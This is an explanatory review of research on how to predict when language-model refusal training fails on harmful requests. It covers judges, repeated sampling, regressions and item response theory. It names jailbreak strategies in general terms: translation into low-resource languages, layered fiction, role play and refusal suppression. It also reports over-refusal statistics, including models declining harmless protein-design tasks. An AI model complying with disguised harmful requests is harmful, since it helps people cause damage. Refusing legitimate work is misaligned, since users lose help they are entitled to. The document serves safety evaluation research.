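# Which properties of a harmful request predict that safety training will fail on it

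## What does it mean for safety training to fail on a request?

A large language model learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, and in doing so it picks up knowledge that could help someone commit fraud, write malicious software or build a weapon. Developers therefore add refusal training, a later stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This works on most plainly harmful requests, but a model may refuse a request in one form and answer it in another. If these failures follow patterns, developers could predict them from a request's properties and fix them before anyone exploits them. Testing this requires a clear definition of failure and a reliable way to count failures, both of which published failure rates often lack.

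### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers pair example requests with the replies they want and adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more probable. For harmful requests, those replies are refusals. Refusals make up a small part of the training mix because the same stage also teaches the model to write code, summarise and converse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a multilingual training set in which 91,642 rows pair a harmful request with a refusal and supply 4.2% of the training signal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues, in which making only about 5% of the examples refusals was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

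To write the safety training replies for its open model Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA first assigns each prompt a response mode, such as a refusal with a brief reason, a pointer to a helpline, or an answer to the harmless part of the request. A model then writes out why the request may be unsafe, followed by a reply consistent with this reasoning. NVIDIA discards any reply that a moderation classifier flags as unsafe. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA took the core prompts from four existing collections and added synthetic prompts, so the examples cover what the collectors thought to include.

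Preference training comes next. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) pairs each harmful request with a safe reply marked "chosen" and an unsafe one marked "rejected", and each harmless request with a helpful reply marked "chosen" and a needless refusal marked "rejected". A second model, the reward model, learns from such pairs to score replies, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation, as *RISA* (2026) summarises it, skips the reward model and learns from the pairs themselves. NVIDIA generated the unsafe replies with several open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* took them only from the model being trained, and most harmful requests yielded no pair because the fine-tuned model never complied with them, which left 1,758 pairs.

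Some developers have moved away from a strict choice between refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, each reply receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A severe violation receives zero reward, however helpful it is. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can receive a substantial reward, and so can a refusal that offers a useful alternative.

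Many products also run an external filter, a separate model that classifies requests and replies as safe or harmful. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents one. A block by the filter can look like a refusal by the main model, even though the main model might have answered. For this reason, Jordan (2026) logged blocks separately when testing nine production models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*.

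### What counts as a failure

A refusal failure occurs when the content of a safety-trained model's reply gives substantial help with a harmful request. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a reply as help if it contains material that directly serves the request, even when it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. A reply that agrees to help but provides no such material counts as a refusal. The failure rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that end in refusal failure.

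Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model declines a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to elements of harmful training examples that also appear in harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and failure rates across 21 open models (r = −0.032), so a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how safe a model is. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and gave unsafe replies to 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe replies to 29.71%. Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Over-refusal and failure do trade off within a single line of training in *How I Aligned Your Model*, where the instruction tuning that lowered the failure rate also raised over-refusal.

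The failure rate also depends on whether the test requests are actually harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests on which models had shown failure rates of 31% to 52% without any disguise. Some requests only asked for tips on using dating apps for adults. Of the ten requests under "political activities", the researchers judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. A high failure rate for a subject may therefore mean only that the benchmark's makers and the model's developers disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

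### How judges score replies

Large tests produce too many replies to read by hand, so researchers use an automated judge to label them. The crudest is keyword matching, which looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts any reply without them as a failure. A trained classifier is a model that has learned from replies with human labels or preferences. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written scoring instructions. Under StrongREJECT, a common set of instructions, the judge decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates its specificity *s* and convincingness *c* from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0 and any other reply scores (*s* + *c* − 2)/8. If a score above 0.5 counts as a failure, a reply rated 3 on both scales is not a failure, but a reply rated 3 on one and 4 on the other is.

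These judges can disagree widely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data, and put them to three small open models. Keyword matching gave a failure rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier 62.7%, and a model judge 2.7%. One model's replies help explain the gap, because 31 of its 50 only translated the request back into English, which gave no help but contained no refusal phrase. The model judge doesn't always give the lowest failure rate. For requests set inside layered fiction, it gave 37.3%, while the classifier found no failures. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated their model judge against independent human labels, so the 2.7% for translated requests may not be accurate, but the 96.0% is clearly wrong.

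Human labels provide a more reliable standard for testing automated judges. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Xie and colleagues collected about 7,000 human labels and compared many judges with them. Keyword matching reached a kappa of 0.37, the HarmBench benchmark's classifier 0.53, and GPT-4o with plain instructions 0.79. A model with only 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on some of the human labels, reached 0.81. A few small models did worse than chance because their own refusal training made them decline to judge the harmful material.

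More recent figures for model judges are similar. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked Claude against a human annotator on 185 replies and found a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe help (0.92 in English and 0.82 in Chinese) and 0.91 for refusal. Unlike the keyword detector above, theirs undercounted unsafe replies, labelling under 1% as unsafe where the model judge found 8% to 13% on average. Two model judges from different companies agreed with each other less than Claude did with the human, at 0.67.

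Average accuracy hides a problem that matters a great deal for prediction. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. The same arithmetic applies to classes of request. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests in English and on 5% in another language, and the judge catches 90% of failures in both, but wrongly flags 2% of safe English replies and 20% of safe replies in the other language. The measured rates are then 6.4% and 23.5%, and language seems to matter when it does not.

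Such uneven errors are plausible. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges gave stable measurements of over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful help, the measure relevant here.

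### Why one reply per request misleads

A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random, favoring likelier options, and a setting called temperature controls how much weight the less likely ones receive. The model can therefore refuse a request once and help with the same request the next time. If it refuses nine times in ten, a test that samples only one reply will probably record the model as safe on that request. The chance of at least one failure in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the chance of failure on a single try. For this model, *p* is 0.1, so the chance of at least one failure in ten tries is about 65%.

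One reply per request may be enough to estimate the average failure rate over a large class of requests, but it can't show whether the rate differs between requests. If safety training fails one time in ten on each of a hundred requests, one reply to each will give about ten failures. If it always fails on ten of them and never on the other ninety, one reply to each will also give ten failures. Only in the second case is there a difference between requests to predict.

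In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's replies to the same harmful request differ. He put 876 requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same label (refusal, partial help or full help). For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the verdict from the fuller set of replies 92.5% of the time. This rate was 98.7% at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely option, and 90.3% at temperature 1. Zhou and colleagues found even less variation at temperature 0. They repeated 370 requests five times on two models, and no request went from a safe reply to an unsafe one, though the wording often changed. Larsen's finer labels, smaller models and somewhat inconsistent judge may account for the difference. He recommends collecting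 one reply per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

Failure rates are much higher when a request counts as failed if any one of many replies fails, so rates based on different numbers of replies do not measure the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 direct requests, with no disguise or argument, to Llama 2. With one reply per request, none of their three judges recorded a failure. With 100 replies per request, the share of requests with at least one failure was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge; an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 replies per request to choose from and the second had one.

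### Why failures might happen

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed the two standard explanations for why safety training fails. According to the competing objectives hypothesis, a model trained to be both helpful and safe answers a harmful request when the request engages its helpfulness training strongly enough to outweigh its refusal training. The hypothesis predicts that failures will depend on wording that gives the model a reason to help, and on dual-use ambiguity, where a legitimate user could want the same answer.

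Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand a request in an unfamiliar form but does not refuse it. A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text and its refusals from a much narrower set of examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that refusal training therefore tends to overfit to the patterns in those examples. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) similarly argue in *SG-Bench* that safety data cannot cover every kind of prompt a model receives in use. The properties that may predict this kind of failure are the request's language, unusual wording, a subject neglected in safety training, and distance from the training examples.

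The hypotheses overlap, and a single failure rarely distinguishes between them. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 fully answering a technical question but refusing a blunter request for the same information. The neutral wording may have led the model to put helpfulness ahead of safety, or the refusal examples in its training may have been mostly blunt. The near-zero correlation across models is evidence against the simplest version of competing objectives, in which every model sits somewhere on one scale from helpful to cautious, but it isn't conclusive because models differ in too many other ways. Mismatched generalisation can explain any failure after the fact, unless someone measures a request's distance from the training examples without looking at where the model failed.

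Six properties of a request give these ideas something to be tested on.

| Property | What it describes | Reason to expect an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The kind of harm involved, such as fraud or self-harm | Mismatched generalisation, if the training examples neglect some subjects |
| Wording | Style, framing and any reasons given | Both hypotheses |
| Language | The language or mixture of languages | Mismatched generalisation |
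| Specificity | How detailed the request is, and whether it seeks something usable or only an explanation | Competing objectives, though the direction is unclear: detail makes a request look like an ordinary task and can also make the harm plainer |
| Dual-use ambiguity | Whether the answer serves legitimate purposes as well as harmful ones | Competing objectives |
| Distance from the training examples | How far the request lies from those used in refusal training | Mismatched generalisation |

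## How can the effect of one property be separated from the rest?

The properties of harmful requests tend to be correlated. In a given benchmark, requests about fraud may be longer and blunter than those about violence, and more of them may be operational, meaning that they ask for something usable, such as a procedure or a template. Suppose a model fails on 30% of operational requests and 10% of all others, regardless of subject. If 80% of the fraud requests but only 20% of the violence requests are operational, the model will fail on 26% of the fraud requests and 14% of the violence requests. Fraud then looks almost twice as risky as violence, even though the subject has no effect.

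Researchers can isolate one property's effect by writing requests that differ only in that property. They can also collect requests that differ in many properties and estimate each one's contribution with a regression. Some studies do both.

### Matched pairs

The two requests in a matched pair differ in only one property, so nothing else about them can explain a consistent difference in the replies. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) creates its pairs through minimal edits, replacing the sensitive target of a request with a harmless one while keeping the topic, key terms and sentence structure.

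Writing such pairs from scratch usually works better than looking for them in existing data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which studies reasoning and memory rather than refusal, compared mathematics problems with factual questions. Length alone strongly predicted which kind a question was. Matching the two kinds by length removed this difference but left only 20 usable examples.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to triples. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. In each set, one task targets a harmless human protein, one a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The three versions did not differ significantly in length, though with 47 requests per version the test could miss a modest difference. No risk-specific technical keyword appeared in only one version, but in the set printed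 as an example, the harmless and riskiest versions name different structure-prediction programs. Changing the target also changes the organism, the protein and its legal status together, so the design can't separate their effects on a model's response.

A similar problem affects tests of stated authority. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a prefix invoking a lawyer or a supreme court to otherwise unchanged requests, and refusals went up. When the prefixes were reworded with the same length and style, refusals stayed far above the level without a prefix. This makes it unlikely that a few particular words caused the effect, but it doesn't rule out length or formality, which the original and reworded prefixes share. The size of the effect also changed with the wording. The open model Apertus refused 34 of 200 requests with the original lawyer prefix and 57 with the reworded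 one.

Researchers can also vary two properties at once. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) presents the same requests in English and Korean, each with an American and a Korean setting. But each added property multiplies the number of versions. Six properties with two values each would require 64 versions of every request, and some combinations would make no sense.

### Building the regression

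A regression can handle requests that differ in many properties at once. The outcome for each reply is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it refuses, and the aim is to estimate *p*, the probability of failure, from the request's properties. Simply adding up effects on *p* could produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression therefore uses the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of failure divided by the probability of refusal. A failure rate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while a rate of 10% has odds of 0.11 and log-odds of −2.2. The regression is

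log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each *x* describes one property. For example, x₁ might be 1 for an operational request and 0 otherwise. The intercept β₀ is the log-odds of failure when every *x* is 0, and each other coefficient is the change in log-odds when its *x* rises by 1 and the rest stay the same. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor by which that rise multiplies the odds of failure.

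In the fraud example, the coefficient for operational requests would be 1.35, an odds ratio of about 3.9, and the coefficient for subject would be zero. The regression can separate the two properties only because each subject includes both operational and non-operational requests. If every fraud request were operational and no violence request were, no regression could do this.

Odds ratios are easy to misread because doubling the odds means about twice as many failures only when failures are rare. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises a failure rate from 1% to 2%, from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%.

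The analysis so far assumes that each property has the same effect in every case. An interaction, which is a coefficient on the product of two variables, lets the effect of one variable depend on the other. For example, if a wording makes one AI model much more likely to fail but has no effect on another, this would appear as an interaction between wording and model.

The other complication is that replies are not independent. If 20 models each answer the same 100 requests, there are 2,000 replies but still only 100 requests. A mixed-effects regression deals with this by adding random intercepts:

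log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ᵢ + β₂x₂ᵢ + … + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here uᵢ is how much more prone to failure request *i* is than its listed properties suggest, and vⱼ is the equivalent for model *j*. The regression assumes that the *u* values follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is large, requests with the same listed properties still differ greatly in how prone they are to failure. When a study covers only a few models, researchers often give each model its own ordinary coefficient instead.

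Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for mixed-effects models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One advantage is that these models separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of AI models averaged about 83%. On one task, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the other task, this pattern was reversed. Separating the two kinds of variation requires extra assumptions about the data, which researchers can partly check.

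Treating replies to the same request, or from the same model, as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on their protein-design tasks and estimated that Anthropic's models had 21 times the odds of refusing. (Most of the requests were for legitimate research, so a refusal was often over-refusal.) The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.6 to 30.3 when they allowed for replies to the same request being related, and from 5.7 to 77.6 when they allowed for replies from the same model being related. Only four of the models came from Anthropic, so the wider interval is the better guide to how the company's models differ from others. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* also warns that ignoring this kind of grouping can make models appear to differ when they don't.

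Logistic regression also breaks down when a group never fails, because the log-odds of a zero probability are minus infinity. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, had to exclude from its regression three models that had no harmful outcomes, which left 27. Its coefficients therefore describe only models that sometimes fail. A milder version of this problem probably affects *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which fitted one regression of over-refusal on model, task, persona and phrasing. Phrasing had a relatively weak effect, while two Qwen models had coefficients of −19.34 relative to a Llama model. The Qwen models probably almost never refused, which would make these coefficients unreliable as estimates. Taken literally, they mean that the odds of refusal were about 250 million times lower for the Qwen models than for the Llama model.

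### A regression on multimodal red-teaming

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, combined matched pairs with a mixed-effects regression to test whether harmful prompts succeed more often when they include an image. Twenty-six red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem, wrote 363 prompts with an image, plus a text-only equivalent of each. The 726 prompts concerned illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, and all used some strategy to get past refusal training, so the results don't cover direct requests.

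Four models answered every prompt once, giving 2,904 replies. Seventeen raters, who did not know which model had written each reply, gave 47,408 ratings of harm on a five-point scale. The failure rate, meaning the share of replies that raters judged harmful, was 62% for Pixtral 12B, 39% for Qwen VL Plus, 19% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. This is not quite the same as the share of replies that gave substantial help with the request.

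The regression included the model, the format (text-only or with an image), the strategy, the type of harm, the way the image was used, and an interaction between model and format. It also had random intercepts for prompt and rater.

| Comparison | Change in log-odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B instead of GPT-4o, prompts with an image | +4.67 | 107 |
| Text-only instead of image, GPT-4o | +2.39 | 10.9 |
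| Text-only instead of image, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | +1.16 | 3.2 |
| Text-only instead of image, Pixtral 12B | +0.18 | 1.2 |
| Text-only instead of image, Qwen VL Plus | −1.00 | 0.37 |
| Role play instead of added noise | +1.43 | 4.2 |
| Illegal activity instead of disinformation | −0.65 | 0.52 |
| A prompt one standard deviation more prone to failure | +1.92 | 6.8 |

Models failed slightly more often on text-only prompts (35%) than on prompts with an image (31%), but the direction of the difference depended on the model. GPT-4o failed on 30% of text-only prompts and 8% of those with an image, while Qwen VL Plus failed on 32% and 45%. A regression without an interaction between model and prompt type would have estimated one modest effect for all models, which fits neither of these two.

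The standard deviation of the random intercept for prompts, 1.92 log-odds, is the most important figure for predicting failures. A prompt one standard deviation more prone to failure than average has about 6.8 times the odds, enough to raise a failure rate of 10% to 43%. This variation remains after the regression accounts for strategy, type of harm and format, and it is larger than the estimated effect of switching from added noise to role play. A logistic model assigns chance a standard variance of 3.29, so differences between prompts make up about half of the variation that the listed properties leave unexplained. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a similar share, about 45%, for differences between test items in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to a user who is wrong. The 1.92 may be somewhat too high, since each model answered each prompt only once and luck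 can make a prompt look more or less dangerous than it is.

Some estimates in the table also support a causal reading better than others. Van Doren and Ford varied the format within pairs, so they have good reason to think that format caused the difference. But the pairs are imperfect. In one published example, the text-only version named a person whom the other version only showed in a picture, so the two differ in specificity as well as format. The red teamers chose their own strategies and what to ask under each type of harm, and they may have used role play on requests where they expected it to work.

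Some of the reported standard errors are also probably too small, including the 0.07 for GPT-4o's format effect. Each reply received about 16 ratings, but the regression has no random intercept for the reply, so it treats those ratings as more independent than they are. The gap between 30% and 8% still leaves little doubt about the direction of the format effect. The evidence on strategies is weaker. Van Doren and Ford list refusal suppression and strategic framing among the effective strategies, but neither differed significantly from added noise.

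A follow-up suggests that even a well-supported coefficient may not hold for newer models. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same prompts to the four models' successors and fitted one regression to both generations. The advantage of text-only prompts was 2.10 log-odds for GPT-4o, but an interaction of −2.15 cancelled it for GPT-5, which failed on 26% of text-only prompts and 27% of the others. The fit did not fully converge, so the coefficients are rough, but the failure rates are consistent with them. The standard deviation for prompts was 1.52, smaller than before but still large. GPT-5 failed more often overall than GPT-4o (27% against 19%), but a different panel of raters scored the newer models and may have been stricter.

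### Item response theory

A random intercept measures how prone to failure a request is, but it assumes that every request separates safe models from unsafe ones equally well. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, removes this assumption. Requests take the place of exam questions and language models take the place of students. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model refuses a harmful request is

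P(refuse) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

- θ is the model's ability, which here means how safe it is.
- *b* is the request's difficulty, the level of safety at which a model has an even chance of refusing it.
- *a* is the request's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of refusal rises around that level.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability.

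If a language model has θ = 1 and a request has discrimination *a* = 1.5, the model refuses with probability σ(1.5), or 82%, when the request's difficulty is 0, and σ(−1.5), or 18%, when it is 2. With a discrimination of 0.5, these probabilities would be 62% and 38%. If every request had the same discrimination, the statistical model would reduce to a logistic regression with an intercept for each request and each language model, without the listed properties as predictors.

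*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold across requests within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected a single shared value on all eight. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model by splitting difficulty into parts for the prompt, the language and the combination of the two.

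The two-parameter model may be too simple, because it places all language models on a single scale of safety. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the models' abilities across benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. Some of the benchmarks measure truthfulness or over-refusal, so a single scale may still suit harmful requests alone. One of the three factors, which they call contextual harm, links the only two benchmarks that they scored by keyword matching. Because the benchmarks' content and scoring method vary together here too, this factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

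A request's estimated difficulty could come from its language, its wording, or a judge that mislabels the replies, and the estimate does not show which. Explaining it requires a further regression of difficulty on the request's properties, which carries the same risk of confusing one property with another. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) notes that education researchers have long tried to predict the difficulty of exam questions from their text. Human judgement may be a poor substitute for such analysis. On a science benchmark, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and how difficult the questions were for 22 language models.

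The difficulty of a request also depends on which models were tested. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) warn against treating difficulty as an intrinsic property of the request. A request that is hard for today's models may be easy for the next generation, and a difficulty of 2 in one study may not be equivalent to a difficulty of 2 in another.

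Finally, there may be too few failures to analyse. On one of Spagliardi and colleagues' six benchmarks, 67 of 77 models replied safely to more than 95% of the requests. If every model refuses a request, its difficulty is low, but the data can't show how low. If every model above some level of safety refuses and every model below it fails, the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced these problems by dropping requests that all models treated alike and by adding assumptions that make extreme estimates more moderate. To test the assumptions, they split the models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench requests with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those requests kept 38% of their discrimination without the assumptions and 76% with them.

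Spagliardi and colleagues also dropped requests on which the models hardly differed, but with 77 models their threshold removed only requests on which all the models agreed. A request on which only one model failed stayed in the data, and because each model answered only once, its estimated difficulty depends on a single reply.

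## Does the subject of the request predict failure?

On average, the subject of a request does predict failure. Models are far more willing to give legal advice than to help with a sexual crime. But much of this gap comes from developers' decisions about what a model may answer, and such differences are a poor guide to where refusal training will fail.

### SORRY-Bench as the 2024 baseline

Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench partly because earlier test sets covered subjects unevenly. Across ten of these sets, requests about fraud were nearly three times as common as requests about self-harm. GPT-4 sorted the existing requests by subject, and four of the researchers read those that did not fit, adding or splitting subjects until they agreed that the list was complete. The final list has 44 subjects in four domains: hate speech, help with crimes and torts, potentially inappropriate topics,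 and potentially unqualified advice. Each subject has ten requests, for a total of 440, all phrased as instructions.

Xie and colleagues put these requests to 56 models. Harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes had the lowest average failure rates, at 9% to 11%. At the other extreme, most models gave legal advice, although Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten requests for it. The average failure rate was below 50% in 36 of the 44 subjects. In 41 subjects, at least one model refused every request, so refusal training can work on nearly every subject on the list.

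Failure rates also varied by model. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 failed on fewer than 10% of all requests, while eight models failed on more than half.

With only ten requests per subject, the figures for a single model are rough. If a model fails on five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%. Averaging over 56 models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but a subject whose ten requests happen to be mild will still look risky. Subject also overlaps with other properties. Many people have a legitimate reason to ask for legal advice, but almost nobody has one to ask for help with a sexual crime, so dual-use ambiguity may explain part of the gap.

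### Results for newer models

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models, four of them both with and without extended reasoning, which gives 16 sets of results. Most of the 200 requests came from SORRY-Bench, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. A classifier sorted the requests into 14 subjects, with at least ten in each. The table counts partial help as failure, and its second column gives the unweighted average of the 16 results.

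| Subject | Average failure rate | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 5% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 15% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 9% | 0% | 7% | 21% | 21% |
| Non-violent crimes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Hate | 22% | 13% | 17% | 35% | 26% |
| Elections | 28% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Defamation | 30% | 17% | 8% | 83% | 58% |
| Specialised advice | 53% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 70% |

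The extremes are much the same as in 2024, with violent and sexual crimes at one end and professional advice at the other. The middle of the range has changed, at least for some developers. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the failure rate fell from 50% to 0% on election requests and from 58% to 8% on defamation requests. Each of these subjects had only about a dozen requests, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

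Filtering may overstate how often Claude Opus 4.6 fails on requests about weapons of mass destruction and similar arms. Claude appears to fail on half of these requests and GPT-4o on none, but Li and colleagues left out requests that a provider's filter had blocked. The filter may have removed the most dangerous weapons requests before Claude could refuse them, leaving only the mildest.

Developers' own tests rank the subjects differently. OpenAI's system card for *ChatGPT agent*, its published account of the model's safety tests, covers two sets of requests. On the standard set, scores for safe replies were at or near 100% in every subject. On a harder set drawn from real use, threatening harassment scored lowest among the listed subjects, at 80%, and extremism scored highest, at 99%. Harassment was among the safest subjects in SORRY-Bench.

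The likely reason is how OpenAI chose the requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built its harder set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A low score for harassment therefore means that OpenAI found difficult examples, but it is weak evidence of how often a typical harassing request succeeds.

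Scores on this kind of test have risen quickly, but more for some subjects than others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the share of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on non-violent crime, and from 9.9% to 4.1% on violent crime. In the 2025 results, ChatGPT agent did worse on non-violent crime than on violent crime. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards, so the reversal may come from new test requests, but one year's ranking of subjects is still a weak basis for predicting the next year's.

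### Policy, thin data and hard-to-recognise harms

Failure rates could differ between subjects for three reasons. Developers may permit answers that a benchmark counts as failures, refusal training may include few examples of some subjects, or a model may not detect that certain requests are harmful. Only the last two are weaknesses in the training.

Policy clearly explains part of the pattern. Most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused SORRY-Bench's requests for advice on adult topics, while GPT-4o answered most of them. OpenAI's May 2024 Model Spec allows models to discuss such topics but not to write erotica on request, and GPT-4o refused all ten requests for explicit sexual content. Its higher failure rate on adult advice therefore reflects a more permissive rule rather than worse safety training.

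Xie and colleagues suggest that larger shifts may also reflect changing priorities. The failure rate rose from 12% to 35% between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and fell from 33% to 7% between Gemini Pro and Gemini 1.5. The evidence for changing priorities is weaker here, because a change in the overall rate could come from a new policy or from better or worse training.

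Measurements of failure are particularly unreliable for professional advice. OpenAI treated "regulated advice", meaning medical or legal advice, as disallowed content when it tested GPT-4.5, and o3 got a perfect score in this category in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. Yet GPT-5, released later the same year, gave at least partial help with half of the specialised-advice requests in Li and colleagues' test. This doesn't imply that refusal training failed, because OpenAI may have relaxed its rules, or its test may have counted general information as safe where Li and colleagues' judge counted it as help.

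Refusal rates can vary widely between developers even within one subject, such as biology. Weidener and colleagues gave every model the same protein-design tasks, described earlier, and found refusal rates from 0.6%, for models from Amazon, DeepSeek and Meta, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6, so the subject cannot explain the spread. Three models refused more than half of the tasks that the researchers had written to be harmless.

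Some refusals of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests come from external filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of the filters that stop Claude Fable 5 from responding to such requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer in Fable's place. A regression that included the subject but not the filter would attribute the filter's refusals to Fable's refusal training. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that the best systems refuse over 90% of high-risk biology prompts by combining safeguards in the model with safeguards around it, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66%.

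The policy can also depend on the user, so the same reply to the same request can be a failure for one user but not for another. OpenAI sets stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as high-risk.

The evidence that thin training data causes failures is much weaker. In Li and colleagues' results, models failed on only 9% of self-harm requests, against 20% for non-violent crimes, even though self-harm was very scarce in the ten older datasets and fraud, which would count as a non-violent crime, was much better covered. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which models fail more often on scarcer subjects. But the ten datasets were mostly for testing, and developers may have collected far more self-harm examples for training.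 A proper test would need the number of refusal examples for each subject in a model's own training data.

Differences within a subject are better evidence that some harms are hard to recognise. Models refuse requests for help with crimes against children about as reliably as anything else in SORRY-Bench. But on *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, GPT-5.4 failed on 58% of prompts, GPT-5.5 on 21.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 7.0% and Claude Fable 5 on 2.3%. The categories with the highest failure rates concern the child's relationship with the AI. In one example, a teenager prefers talking to the model over classmates. Such conversations contain no forbidden request, so the model has to infer the risk, and many of these failures fall outside the definition of refusal failure. Some may have occurred because developers had not yet written a policy for them.

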